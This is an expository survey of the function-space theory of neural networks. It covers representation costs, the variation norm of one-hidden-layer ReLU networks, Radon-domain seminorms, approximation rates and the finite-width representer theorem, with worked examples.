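# Banach-space descriptions of neural networks: function classes, depth and implicit regularisation

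## Functions, parameters and norms: the background

A neural network is a formula with adjustable numbers, its weights, that turns an input such as an image into an output such as a label. Training sets the weights, but many different settings compute the same function. Predictions depend only on the function, so one branch of learning theory describes networks by the functions they compute. It assigns each function a size, which is small if some network with small weights computes that function. For several kinds of network, this size behaves like a length, and the functions of finite size form a Banach space, a type of space that mathematicians have studied since the 1920s. Researchers use these spaces to study which functions a network can represent with small weights, how much data it takes to learn them and which of them training finds.

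### Why counting weights does not settle the matter

A layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and usually adds constants, the biases. Between one layer and the next, an activation function acts on every coordinate separately. The ReLU, max(0, t), is the activation function that matters most here. It keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero, and its usual shorthand is (t)₊. Each coordinate at such an intermediate stage is a neuron, the neurons of one stage make up a hidden layer, and their number is the width. The depth L is the number of layers of weights, so L = 2 means one hidden layer. A network of depth 2 and width K with a single output computes

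f(x) = Σₖ vₖ(wₖ·x + bₖ)₊, k = 1, …, K,

where wₖ holds the incoming weights of neuron k, bₖ is its bias and vₖ is its outgoing weight.

Neural networks often have far more weights than training examples. A network with 784 pixel inputs and a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons has 785,000 weights, while MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images. Infinitely many functions can then fit the data exactly. This happens even with two data points, (0, 0) and (1, 1), and a network of width 2. One exact fit is (x)₊, which is a straight line between the points and leaves the second neuron switched off. Another is 201(x)₊ − 400(x − ½)₊, which climbs to 100.5 at x = ½ and returns to 1 at x = 1. Both have zero training error and the same number of weights, but their predictions at x = ½ differ by 100.

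For this reason, Parhi's lecture course *A Function-Space Tour of Data Science* (2026) calls the bare fitting problem ill-posed. Parhi also dismisses the popular explanation that networks work because they can approximate any continuous function, since polynomials and Fourier series can do that too.

Weight decay distinguishes between equally good fits by adding a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the training loss, so the fit with the smallest sum has the lowest total. (The examples below leave the biases out of the penalty.) It remains unclear what small weights imply about the function.

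### Norms and the spaces that go with them

Rosasco points out in *Infinite Width Neural Networks & RKBS*, a set of MIT lecture slides, that for a linear model f(x) = w·x, adding two weight vectors adds the two functions, and the length of w is a norm on the functions. Neither fact carries over to networks. Consider a single neuron v(wx)₊ with one input. The settings (v, w) = (1, 1) and (1, −1) give (x)₊ and (−x)₊, whose sum is |x|. Adding the weights gives (2, 0), which has positive length but computes the zero function.

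The theory uses two concepts from functional analysis, norms and Banach spaces. A norm assigns a length to every element of a vector space. Only the zero element has length zero, multiplying an element by a number c multiplies its length by |c|, and the length of a sum is never more than the sum of the lengths (the triangle inequality). On the plane, |a| + |b| is a norm of the point (a, b). A Banach space is a vector space with a norm in which every sequence whose terms eventually all lie arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the space. For example, the continuous functions on the interval [0, 1] form a Banach space if the norm of a function is its largest absolute value.

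A Hilbert space is a Banach space whose norm comes from an inner product, a generalised dot product, through ‖f‖ = √⟨f, f⟩. Examples include ordinary three-dimensional space and L², the space of functions whose square has a finite integral. The inner product defines angles and projections, which general Banach spaces lack, and this makes Hilbert spaces much easier to work in.

The dual of a Banach space consists of its continuous linear functionals, the continuous maps that turn each element into a number and respect sums and multiples. For the continuous functions on [0, 1], "take the value at ½" and "take the average" are both elements of the dual. Both integrate the function against a distribution of mass, which is concentrated at ½ for the first and spread evenly for the second. The full dual of this space is the space of signed measures, which are distributions of positive and negative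 mass. Its norm is the total variation, the sum of the positive mass and the absolute value of the negative mass. A measure with mass 3 at one point and −2 at another has total variation 5, although its net mass is 1. Signed measures matter here because the outgoing weights of a one-hidden-layer network place positive and negative mass on neurons, and the variation norm measures that mass.

Deep networks require something weaker than a norm, called a quasi-norm, which satisfies the triangle inequality only up to a constant factor, ‖f + g‖ ≤ C(‖f‖ + ‖g‖). For example, (√|a| + √|b|)² is a quasi-norm of the point (a, b) in the plane. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have size 1, but their sum (1, 1) has size 4, so C must be at least 2, and C = 2 is enough. The midpoint (½, ½) has size 2, so the set of points of size at most 1 curves inwards between its corners. Much of convex analysis assumes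 that this set is convex.

### Kernel methods as the model to imitate

The translation from parameters to functions is complete for kernel methods, an older family. Their function spaces are reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces (RKHSs).

An arbitrary Hilbert space of functions will not do for learning. Parhi's example is L² with its own norm as the penalty. The function that equals yᵢ at each data point xᵢ and zero everywhere else fits the data perfectly and has norm zero, because isolated points contribute nothing to an integral. It also predicts nothing. An RKHS excludes such spikes by requiring, for each input x, a constant Cₓ with

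|f(x)| ≤ Cₓ‖f‖ for every f in the space.

A function that is large anywhere then has a large norm. Requiring smoothness is one way to get this property. If the norm includes the squares of all derivatives up to order s in d dimensions, the space is an RKHS exactly when s > d/2. For smaller s, a spike can be made ever thinner without increasing its norm. A reproducing kernel Banach space, the version needed for network theory, still satisfies the inequality but does not require an inner product.

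One can also build an RKHS from parameters. The construction uses a kernel, a symmetric function k(x, z) of two inputs for which every double sum ΣᵢΣⱼ aᵢaⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) is at least zero. The most familiar example is the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − z‖²/2σ²). The double sum defines the squared norm of a finite combination f = Σⱼ aⱼk(·, xⱼ), where the centres xⱼ can be any inputs. The space consists of all such combinations and their limits in this norm. By the Moore–Aronszajn theorem, it is the only RKHS with kernel k. Its inner product has the reproducing property ⟨k(x, ·), f⟩ = f(x), so evaluating a function amounts to taking an inner product. The inequality above follows with Cₓ = √k(x, x).

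Now fit n data points by minimising

Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ‖f‖²

over the whole space, usually an infinite-dimensional one. The representer theorem gives the form of the solution:

f*(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ k(x, xᵢ), i = 1, …, n.

The sum runs over the data points and nothing else. Parhi's proof sketch takes two lines. Replace f(xᵢ) by ⟨k(xᵢ, ·), f⟩ and set the derivative with respect to f to zero, which gives

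Σᵢ 2(f*(xᵢ) − yᵢ) k(xᵢ, ·) + 2λf* = 0.

Solving for f* yields the sum, with coefficients aᵢ = (yᵢ − f*(xᵢ))/λ, the remaining error at each point divided by λ. With a single data point, y = 1, k(x₁, x₁) = 1 and λ = 1, the equation becomes a = 1 − a, so a = ½ and f*(x₁) = ½, half the observed value. With n points, the search over functions reduces to a search over n coefficients. Ongie and Parhi (2026) state the theorem for a broad class of losses, not only squared error, in *Representation Costs in Data Science*, which puts kernels, wavelets and neural networks into one framework.

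A very wide network is a kernel method if its incoming weights stay fixed at random values and the penalty falls on the squares of its outgoing weights. Rosasco writes the kernel as an average of products of neurons. Once the incoming weights can change as well, the kernel description no longer applies.

Kernel methods also have a limitation. With squared error, their predictions depend linearly on the labels y, and linear methods cannot be smooth in one region and sharp in another. For functions of one variable whose slope has finite total variation, Parhi reports that the best linear method reaches a squared error of order n^(−3/4) from n noisy samples, while the best nonlinear methods reach n^(−4/5). Smoothing splines, a classical kernel method, do no better than the linear rate. The gap is modest in one dimension, but more data will not close it. Researchers studying networks want to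 keep the pattern of kernel methods, in which a penalty on parameters becomes a norm on functions and the fitting problem has a finite answer, but in a space that is no longer Hilbert.

### One neuron and its many weights

The first step towards such a norm needs only one neuron. For any γ > 0 the ReLU satisfies (γt)₊ = γ(t)₊, so the weights (v, w) and (v/γ, γw) give the same function v(wx)₊. Weight decay does not charge them the same. Take the penalty (v² + w²)/2:

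| v | w | function | penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 16(x)₊ | 128.5 |
| 8 | 2 | 16(x)₊ | 34 |
| 4 | 4 | 16(x)₊ | 16 |
| 2 | 8 | 16(x)₊ | 34 |

Rebalancing v = 8 and w = 2 to 4 and 4 cuts the penalty from 34 to 16 without changing any prediction. No other rescaling gives a smaller penalty, because (|v| − |w|)² ≥ 0 rearranges to (v² + w²)/2 ≥ |v||w|, with equality exactly when |v| = |w|. Rescaling does not change the product |v||w|, so the product depends on the function and not on how it is written. With several inputs, w is a vector and its length ‖w‖ replaces |w|.

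A trained network that minimises its loss plus weight decay must therefore balance every ReLU neuron in this way, since rescaling an unbalanced neuron would lower the total. Although the penalty is written with squares, its minimum scales like a norm. Doubling the function 16(x)₊ doubles the minimum penalty from 16 to 32, whereas a squared norm would quadruple. With every neuron balanced, the penalty over a whole hidden layer is Σₖ |vₖ|‖wₖ‖, a sum of absolute values. Penalties of this type tend to set many terms to exactly zero.

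It also distinguishes the two fits from earlier. Its value is 1 for the straight line (x)₊ and 201 + 400 = 601 for the detour 201(x)₊ − 400(x − ½)₊.

### Representation cost and native space

Nothing in the recipe is special to one neuron. Let θ stand for all the parameters of a model, f_θ for the function they compute and C(θ) for the penalty. Following Ongie and Parhi, the cost of a function that the model can compute exactly is

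R(f) = the infimum of C(θ) over all θ with f_θ = f,

where the infimum is the least value or, if no θ attains it, the greatest lower bound.

That leaves out functions that finite networks can approximate arbitrarily well but cannot represent exactly. For example, no finite ReLU network computes x²/2 on [0, 1], because the graph of such a network consists of finitely many straight pieces. But a sum of K neurons (x − tₖ)₊, with breakpoints tₖ evenly spaced between 0 and 1 and outgoing weights 1/K, converges to x²/2 as K grows. Each neuron adds 1/K to the network's cost, so the total is 1 for every K. It would be odd to give x²/2 an infinite cost when networks of cost 1 approximate it arbitrarily well.

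There is a more practical reason too. A fitting problem over a set with missing limits may have no solution, only a sequence of ever better candidates whose limit lies outside the set. Ongie and Parhi therefore extend the cost to limits. On a closed and bounded domain, and under conditions that hold for the usual models, the extended cost is

R(f) = lim (ε → 0) of the infimum of C(θ) over all θ with |f_θ(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x.

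This is the representation cost. The native space is the set of all functions for which it is finite.

Even with limits included, the native space does not contain every continuous function, although by universal approximation networks can approximate them all. For example, √x is continuous on [0, 1], but between 0 and 0.0001 it rises by 0.01, an average slope of 100, and this average grows without bound as the interval shrinks towards 0. The slope of a one-hidden-layer network never exceeds Σₖ |vₖ|‖wₖ‖. The representation costs of networks that approach √x must therefore grow without bound, so √x is not in the native space.

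The architecture, the penalty and the surrounding space of candidate functions determine the native space, independently of the data. For kernel combinations with the double sum as penalty, and under a mild smoothness condition on the kernel, Ongie and Parhi recover the RKHS as the native space and its squared norm as the cost. One hidden layer with weight decay gives the variation norm. For deeper networks, Parhi still listed whether the native space is even a linear space as an open question in lectures in February 2026. Ongie and Parhi's June paper identifies the cost as a power of a quasi-norm, apart from functions whose cost is zero.

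One can then replace the problem over weights with a problem over functions. If the loss is continuous, Ongie and Parhi prove that minimising loss plus λC(θ) over the parameters and minimising loss plus λR(f) over the native space have the same optimal value, and that optimal weights give an optimal function. The converse requires a representer theorem, because an optimal function may be only a limit of networks that no network represents exactly.

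A bound on the norm can also limit the Rademacher complexity of a class of functions. On n data points, this complexity is the average, over random signs sᵢ = ±1, of the largest value that (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ f(xᵢ) takes for f in the class. A class that can fit random signs can also fit noise in the labels, so the complexity bounds the gap between training and test error. For functions of norm at most B in an RKHS with k(x, x) ≤ 1, the complexity is at most B/√n, however many parameters are needed to describe the functions.

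### Penalties and algorithms

All of this assumes that the penalty is part of the training problem. Ongie and Parhi state that they study explicit regularisation and that their results do not depend on the algorithm that does the minimising. Practitioners also train networks with little or no penalty. The algorithm and its starting point then determine which of the many exact fits training reaches, and this selection is called implicit regularisation. Establishing whether it matches some representation cost requires an analysis of the algorithm.

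In linear problems, gradient descent can find exactly the solution of smallest Euclidean norm without a norm penalty. For example, if the only requirement is w₁ + w₂ = 2, gradient descent on the squared error from (0, 0) moves both coordinates by the same amount at every step and ends at (1, 1), the solution of smallest norm. The result depends on the starting point: from (1, 0), it ends at (1.5, 0.5), which has a larger norm.

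## The variation norm for networks with one hidden layer

For a network with one hidden layer and weight decay, the representation cost has an explicit formula. Researchers arrived at the native space from approximation theory, Fourier analysis and spline theory, so the space has three names: variation space, Barron space and Radon bounded-variation space.

### Two definitions

We write a neuron as (w·x − t)₊ with ‖w‖ = 1, so t is minus the bias. The neuron is zero on one side of the hyperplane w·x = t and rises with slope 1 on the other. We call this hyperplane the neuron's hinge and t its offset. The hinge is a line in two dimensions and a point in one.

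Now fix a bounded region Ω, such as the unit ball, and collect all the neurons whose hinge meets Ω, together with those whose hinge lies slightly outside it. Siegel and Xu (2022), in *Characterization of the Variation Spaces Corresponding to Shallow Neural Networks*, define the variation norm by geometry. Let H contain every finite combination Σₖ aₖφₖ of these neurons φₖ with Σₖ |aₖ| ≤ 1, and every limit of such combinations in L²(Ω). In other words, H is the closed convex hull of the neurons and their negatives. The norm of f is the factor by which H must grow to reach f:

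‖f‖_V = the infimum of all c > 0 for which f/c lies in H.

The function 3φ₁ − 2φ₂ has norm at most 5, because dividing it by 5 gives coefficients whose absolute values sum to 1. The norm may be smaller, since a function can have many representations. *Representation formulas and pointwise properties for Barron functions* (E and Wojtowytsch, 2020) gives the example of x₁² + x₂² on the unit disc. Neurons can produce this function with weight vectors along the two axes, along any other pair of perpendicular directions, or spread equally over all directions.

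The second definition replaces the sum by an integral against a signed measure μ on the pairs (w, t):

f(x) = ∫ (w·x − t)₊ dμ(w, t),

and takes the least total variation of any μ that gives f. Siegel and Xu prove that the two norms are equal whenever the set of neurons is compact, meaning that every sequence in it has a subsequence converging to another member. Unit weights and bounded offsets guarantee this for the ReLU. Smooth sigmoids, the S-shaped activation functions of older networks, do not have the property if their weights are unrestricted. Ever steeper sigmoids converge to a step, so the step lies in the closed hull, but no finite measure on smooth sigmoids produces a jump.

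The variation space, which contains all functions of finite variation norm, is a Banach space but not a Hilbert space. In a Hilbert space, ‖f + g‖² + ‖f − g‖² equals 2‖f‖² + 2‖g‖². Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, show that this fails for two neurons with different hinges through the origin. Each neuron has norm 1, while their sum and difference both have norm 2, so the left side is 8 and the right side is 4. Therefore, no kernel can reproduce this norm.

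### From weight decay to total mass

When every neuron is balanced, as above, the weight decay penalty on a hidden layer is Σₖ |vₖ|‖wₖ‖. We can move the length of wₖ into the outgoing weight, so that wₖ is now a unit vector inside the activation, the coefficient outside is aₖ = vₖ‖wₖ‖, and the penalty is Σₖ |aₖ|. Such a network is a measure with mass aₖ at the point (wₖ, tₖ), and if the neurons are distinct, its penalty is the total variation of that measure.

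When the width is unbounded, Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, describe the functions with penalty at most B as the closed convex hull of neurons and their negatives, scaled by B, plus arbitrary constants. The constants appear because the penalty omits the biases. As T grows, the scaled neuron (1/T)(w·x + T)₊ approaches the constant 1, while its penalty, 1/T, tends to zero.

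Distant hinges also cause a technical problem, since the integral over neurons may diverge. Ongie and colleagues therefore subtract from each neuron its value at the origin:

f(x) = ∫ [(w·x − t)₊ − (−t)₊] dμ(w, t) + c.

The bracket never exceeds ‖x‖ in absolute value, so the integral converges for every measure of finite total mass. They prove that the representation cost of f equals the least total mass among the measures that represent f in this formula.

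For the usual convex losses, the training problem is convex in μ but not in the weights. It has minimisers with finitely many neurons.

### One input

With a single input, a neuron faces either right, (x − t)₊, or left, (t − x)₊. Let p be the measure that gives the mass of the right-facing neurons at each t, and q the one for the left-facing neurons. Each neuron changes the slope of f by its own coefficient at its hinge and nowhere else, so

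f″ = p + q.

The second derivative here includes point masses at kinks. Thus f determines the combined mass at every hinge, and the cost can be no less than ∫|f″|. The only freedom left is to exchange right-facing for left-facing neurons at the same hinge. Since (x − t)₊ − (t − x)₊ = x − t, such an exchange adds a straight line. The slopes at the two ends determine how much of this is necessary. Far to the left the slope is −∫q, far to the right it is ∫p, and their sum ∫(p − q) cannot exceed the total mass in absolute value. Savarese and colleagues show that the larger of these two lower bounds is always attainable:

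R(f) = max( ∫|f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(∞)| ).

The hat function (x + 1)₊ − 2(x)₊ + (x − 1)₊ is a triangle of height 1 between −1 and 1. Its slope is 0, then 1, then −1, then 0, so the sizes of its changes are 1, 2 and 1, which sum to 4. Both end slopes are zero, so the norm is 4.

| function | ∫\|f″\| | sum of end slopes, absolute value | cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x)₊ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x | 0 | 2 | 2 |
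| \|x\| | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| hat | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The straight line x has variation norm 2 even though it never bends, because a ReLU network must represent it as (x)₊ − (−x)₊. Ongie and colleagues remove this complication by adding a term v·x to the network and leaving v out of the penalty. The resulting measure of size is ∫|f″|. This is a seminorm, which has all the properties of a norm except that some nonzero functions, here the straight lines, have size zero.

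A slope that rises from 0 to 1 contributes 1 to the norm whether it rises at a single point or gradually, so the number of kinks does not matter. A hat of height 1 on the interval from −ε to ε contributes 4/ε, which grows as the hat gets steeper.

### Several inputs

In one dimension the second derivative directly gives the mass at each hinge. With more inputs, many hinges pass through the same point x, and the Laplacian Δf, the sum of the second derivatives along the axes, adds up their masses. The total mass cannot in general be found by integrating the size of the matrix of second derivatives over a large ball of radius r and dividing by r^(d−1), the rate at which the crease of a single neuron grows. Savarese and colleagues showed this with a function that adds up the hat functions h(w·x) over all directions w. Its total mass is 4 times the area of the unit sphere, but its second derivatives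 fall off so quickly that the rescaled integral tends to zero.

The correct formula has to recover the mass of each hinge from a function in which the hinges overlap. Computed tomography poses a similar problem, since a scanner measures totals along lines and a computer reconstructs the tissue at each point. Ongie and colleagues use the same mathematics. Parhi and Nowak (2020), in *Banach Space Representer Theorems for Neural Networks and Ridge Splines*, write the result as a sequence of operations:

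1. Take the Radon transform of f, which assigns to each hyperplane (w, t) the integral of f over it.
2. Apply a filter in the offset t, which multiplies the component of frequency σ by |σ|^(d−1).
3. Differentiate twice with respect to t.
4. Take the total variation of the resulting measure and multiply it by 1/(2(2π)^(d−1)).

The result is a seminorm, written |f|_R below. It equals the representation cost with the free term v·x and is zero exactly for the affine functions v·x + c.

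A single neuron a(w₁·x − t₁)₊ in the plane shows why the filter is necessary. Its second derivatives vanish except on the hinge, where the Laplacian has density a per unit of length. The Radon transform of the Laplacian equals the second t-derivative of the Radon transform of f, so steps 1 and 3 together integrate the Laplacian over every line. The integral over a line that crosses the hinge at angle θ is a/|sin θ|, so without the filter one neuron would appear to have mass in every direction. For each direction w other than ±w₁, this integral does not depend on t, so it has frequency zero and the filter multiplies it by zero. Only point masses at (w₁, t₁) and (−w₁, −t₁) remain, and these describe the same line. The constant in step 4 corrects for this double counting, and the result is |a|.

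For a finite network in which no two neurons share a hinge, the seminorm is Σₖ |aₖ|, which agrees with weight decay. With one input, the hyperplanes are points, the filter has no effect, and the formula reduces to ∫|f″|. The integrals in step 1 diverge for many functions, including single neurons, so Ongie and colleagues define the seminorm rigorously by duality, integrating f against smooth test functions.

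Without the free term v·x, there is no longer an exact formula for the representational cost in several dimensions. Let g be the average gradient of f over a sphere, in the limit as its radius goes to infinity. Ongie and colleagues prove that the cost lies between max(|f|_R, 2‖g‖) and |f|_R + 2‖g‖. In one dimension, 2|g| is the absolute value of the sum of f's slopes at −∞ and +∞, and the lower bound is exact. For |x₁| + x₂ in the plane, the upper bound is exact.

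### How the definitions fit together

The variation norm concerns functions on a bounded region, whereas the Radon seminorm concerns functions on the whole of ℝᵈ and ignores affine terms. Siegel and Xu connect the two. For f on a bounded region Ω,

the smallest ‖f + p‖_V over affine functions p = the smallest |F|_R over all extensions F of f to ℝᵈ.

Adding the L² norm of f to the right-hand side gives a full norm, which agrees with ‖f‖_V up to constants that depend on the dimension and the region.

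They also compare the variation norm with the Barron norm, which E and Wojtowytsch study. The Barron norm averages |v|(‖w‖ + |b|) over a probability distribution of neurons, where b is the bias and, in Siegel and Xu's version, ‖w‖ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates of w. On a bounded region, the Barron norm lies between a constant times the variation norm and a constant times √d times the variation norm. The factor √d comes from vectors such as (1, …, 1)/√d, whose Euclidean length is 1 but whose coordinates sum to √d. The three constructions therefore contain the same functions on a bounded region, but a bound in one norm can become considerably weaker when converted to another.

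### Functions inside the space

A ridge function has the form g(w·x), so it varies in only one direction. If ‖w‖ = 1 and g has a finite variation norm in one dimension, then replacing each neuron (s − t)₊ in a representation of g by (w·x − t)₊ gives a representation of the ridge function, whose norm is therefore at most that of g. For example, a hat function of w·x has norm at most 4, even with a thousand inputs. The norm of a function of three projections of the input is at most that of the corresponding function of three variables. Sums of such functions also belong to the space, and they may have kinks.

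Functions that vary in all directions have to be smoother. Steps 2 and 3 differentiate d + 1 times in total, and Ongie and colleagues show that in odd dimensions a function has finite seminorm if all its derivatives up to order d + 1 are absolutely integrable. The smoothness required of their radial bumps grows with the dimension. The bump that equals (1 − ‖x‖²)ᵏ inside the unit ball and zero outside has finite seminorm in odd dimensions from 3 upwards exactly when k ≥ (d + 1)/2. With k = 2, the seminorm is about 46 in three dimensions and infinite in five. A bump of the form exp(−1/(1 − ‖x‖²)) has derivatives of every order and is in the space in every odd dimension.

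Shrinking any function horizontally by a factor ε multiplies its seminorm by 1/ε, as with the one-dimensional hat. Thin spikes at the data points therefore have large seminorms in every dimension. Ongie and colleagues note that a penalty based on fewer than d + 1 derivatives would not grow as the spikes narrow.

### Why the pyramid is outside

The pyramid max(0, 1 − ‖x‖₁), where ‖x‖₁ = |x₁| + … + |x_d|, is the hat function when d = 1, but its seminorm is infinite for d ≥ 2. Ongie and colleagues derived this from the Fourier transform, which must decay rapidly along every ray if a function has finite seminorm.

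In the plane, the pyramid has a crease along the vertical axis x₁ = 0. Its slope in the x₁ direction jumps from 1 to −1 across this axis where |x₂| < 1, and there is no jump where |x₂| > 1 because the function is zero there. Suppose that a measure of finite total mass represented the pyramid. The jump at a point on the axis can come only from neurons whose hinge passes through that point. Neurons hinged on the axis itself contribute the same jump along its entire length. Every other hinge meets the axis in at most one point, so, because the total mass is finite, the other neurons can contribute a jump at only countably many points. The jump must therefore have the same value at all but countably many points of the axis. Since the pyramid's jump is −2 on one stretch and 0 on another, no such measure can represent it.

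The obstruction does not arise in one dimension, because a hinge there is a point and there is no crease to continue. Nor does it arise inside the diamond ‖x‖₁ ≤ 1, where the pyramid equals 1 − |x₁| − |x₂| and has variation norm at most 4. Cutting this function off at zero takes it out of the space. A network with two hidden layers can make this cut, since the first layer computes the absolute values and the second applies a ReLU to 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|. As with √x, one-hidden-layer networks can still approximate the pyramid, but only with variation norms that grow without bound.

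McCarty (2023), in *Piecewise Linear Functions Representable with Infinite Width Shallow ReLU Neural Networks*, proved a conjecture of Ongie and colleagues that a continuous function with finitely many linear pieces has finite variation norm only if some finite network with one hidden layer computes it exactly. The proof separates the point masses of the measure from the rest. Only point masses can produce the creases of a piecewise linear function, and once opposite-facing neurons have been merged, a measure without point masses that produces a piecewise linear function must be zero. For d ≥ 2, no finite network with one hidden layer computes a nonzero piecewise linear function that vanishes outside a bounded set, so all such functions have infinite variation norm.

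Functions in the space cannot have curved creases either. E and Wojtowytsch prove that the points where such a function is not differentiable lie in countably many affine subspaces, each of dimension at most d − 1. The distance from x to the unit circle has a crease along the circle, so it is not in the space. The distance from x to the origin fails to be differentiable only at the origin, which is consistent with the theorem, and it is in the space. In the plane, ‖x‖ is π/2 times the average of |w·x| over all unit vectors w, and each |w·x| has variation norm 2, so ‖x‖ has variation norm at most π.

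### Barron's Fourier class

The name "Barron space" invites confusion with an older and smaller class. In 1993 Andrew Barron studied functions through their Fourier transform f̂, which decomposes a function into waves, with |f̂(ξ)| as the amplitude at frequency ξ. The spectral Barron norm of order s is

∫ (1 + ‖ξ‖)ˢ |f̂(ξ)| dξ.

Barron used s = 1 for sigmoids, and results for the ReLU use s = 2. The 2 comes from the one-dimensional formula, because a wave cos(ξ·x) is a ridge function whose second derivative along its own direction has size ‖ξ‖². On a bounded region, its variation norm is therefore at most of order 1 + ‖ξ‖². Summing these bounds over the waves in f, weighted by their amplitudes, bounds the variation norm of f. DeVore, Nowak and colleagues (2023) state the result in *Weighted variation spaces and approximation by shallow ReLU networks* as ‖f‖_V ≤ C‖f‖, where the norm on the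 right is the spectral norm of order 2 and C depends only on the diameter of the region.

The reverse inequality fails, as the hat function again shows. E and Wojtowytsch give its Fourier transform as (2 − 2cos ξ)/(√(2π) ξ²). Multiplying by ξ² leaves (2 − 2cos ξ)/√(2π), which oscillates without decaying, so the integral is infinite. Yet three neurons represent the hat exactly, with output weights whose absolute values sum to 4. More generally, functions of finite spectral norm with s ≥ 1 have continuous first derivatives, which rules out every ReLU neuron whose hinge crosses the region.

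Siegel and Xu show that the spectral Barron space is also a variation space, with waves (1 + ‖ξ‖)⁻ˢ exp(2πiξ·x) in place of neurons. On a bounded region, a function's variation norm equals the smallest spectral norm of any of its extensions. A finite spectral norm is a useful sufficient condition for membership of the ReLU space. E and Wojtowytsch deduce from it that a function on a region with a smooth boundary belongs to the ReLU space if it has more than d/2 + 2 square-integrable derivatives. In 100 dimensions this means 53 derivatives, which is a strong assumption about any function that comes from data.

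Savarese and colleagues add that Barron's norm bounds only the outgoing weights of a sigmoidal network, so it does not measure the size of the whole network. Barron's construction approximates waves by steps and steps by sigmoids, and the incoming weights grow without limit as the sigmoids approach steps.

### How many neurons an approximation needs

The integral representation leads directly to an approximation with m neurons. Let μ represent f with total mass M = ‖f‖_V. Draw m neurons independently, with probabilities proportional to |μ|, give each the coefficient M/m with the sign of μ at that neuron, and add them up. The expected value of this random network is f. If no neuron has L² norm above K, the expected squared error is at most K²M²/m, so at least one draw satisfies

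‖f − f_m‖ ≤ K‖f‖_V m^(−1/2), with the error measured in L²(Ω).

This argument goes back to Bernard Maurey, and Barron applied it to neural networks. The coefficients of f_m have absolute sum M, so the norm of each approximating network is no larger than that of f. Siegel and Xu also prove a converse: if networks whose coefficients have absolute sum at most M converge to f, then f belongs to the space and has norm at most M.

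The exponent ½ does not depend on the dimension d, whereas the error in approximating functions with s derivatives is typically of order m^(−s/d). With s = 2 and d = 100, and ignoring constants, an error of 0.1 requires 10⁵⁰ terms, compared with 100 neurons under the variation-space bound. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of networks, because the two rates apply to different sets of functions. DeVore and colleagues point out that the Fourier condition becomes harder to satisfy as d increases, and Ongie and colleagues' bumps show that the same is true of the variation norm.

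Random sampling does not exploit the fact that ReLU neurons with nearby hinges are nearly equal. Later work did, and improved the rate to

m^(−1/2 − 3/(2d)),

with a constant that depends on d. The exponent is 2 in one dimension, 1 in three, 0.65 in ten and 0.515 in a hundred, so the improvement is large only when there are few inputs. Parhi and Nowak (2026), in *Compositional Function Spaces for Deep Learning*, report that sharp bounds on the rate for the ReLU space are now available. For the smaller spectral class of order 2, DeVore and colleagues know of no better exponent but also of no proof that this one is optimal.

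Networks can approximate some functions outside the variation space at the same rate as those inside it, even when that rate is sharp for the space. On the unit disc, the neuron (x₁ − 0.99)₊ is nonzero on less than a thousandth of the area and never exceeds 0.01, yet its coefficient counts as much in the variation norm as that of a neuron whose hinge runs through the centre. DeVore and colleagues define weighted variation spaces, in which coefficients count for less the closer the hinge lies to the boundary. These spaces are strictly larger than the variation space and have the same approximation rate. They also depend on the shape of the region, so a ball and a cube have different spaces.

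The weight-decay penalty |v|‖w‖, by contrast, is the same wherever the hinge lies, so some functions that small networks approximate efficiently have infinite representation cost. When DeVore and colleagues wrote, nobody had an exact description of the functions of two or more inputs that m neurons approximate at a given rate. Parhi and Nowak still listed the problem as open in February 2026.

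## Duality and finite solutions for one hidden layer

Most functions in the variation space are not finite networks, but for N data points and the usual losses, at least one of the best fits in the space is a network with at most N neurons. It is therefore enough to search over networks of width N. Bartolucci, De Vito and colleagues (2021) prove this in *Understanding Neural Networks with Reproducing Kernel Banach Spaces* for a wide class of activation functions, assuming that the loss is convex in the prediction and grows without bound as the prediction moves away from the label.

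### From N data points to N neurons

The proof starts from the integral representation f(x) = ∫ φ(x) dμ(φ) over neurons φ, where the penalty is the total variation of μ. At a fixed data point xᵢ, φ(xᵢ) depends continuously on φ, so the prediction f(xᵢ) is the integral of a fixed continuous function against μ. Signed measures form the dual of the continuous functions, so this integral is a duality pairing, and the N data points affect μ only through N such pairings.

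Proving that a best measure exists requires some form of compactness. The unit ball of measures is not compact in the total variation norm. For example, the unit masses on the neurons (x − 1/n)₊, for n = 1, 2, 3, …, all lie at distance 2 from one another, so no subsequence converges, although the neurons themselves approach (x)₊. Convergence is easier in the weak* topology, where μₙ converges to μ if ∫ψ dμₙ converges to ∫ψ dμ for every continuous function ψ of the neurons that tends to zero at infinity. In this topology, the unit masses converge to the unit mass on (x)₊. By the Banach–Alaoglu theorem, closed balls in a dual space are weak* compact. A sequence of measures whose objective values approach the infimum therefore has a limit point. The limit point's predictions are limits of the sequence's predictions, and its total mass is no larger than the sequence's in the limit, so it is a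 minimiser.

The third step finds the extreme points of the unit ball, which are the points that do not lie strictly between two other points of the ball, like the corners of a square. A measure with mass ⅔ on one neuron and −⅓ on another is not extreme, because it is a weighted average of a mass of 1 on the first neuron and a mass of −1 on the second. Every measure in the ball that spreads its mass over more than one neuron is likewise a weighted average of two others, so the extreme points are the masses of 1 or −1 on a single neuron.

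An optimal solution needs at most N neurons. Each neuron φ gives a point (φ(x₁), …, φ(x_N)) in N-dimensional space. The predictions available with total mass at most M form the convex hull of these points and their negatives, scaled by M. If M is the mass of an optimal measure, the optimal predictions lie on the boundary of this hull, since a point in the interior could be reached with less mass. They therefore lie on a supporting hyperplane and are a weighted average of the scaled points and negatives on it. The hyperplane has dimension N − 1, so by Carathéodory's theorem N of these are enough.

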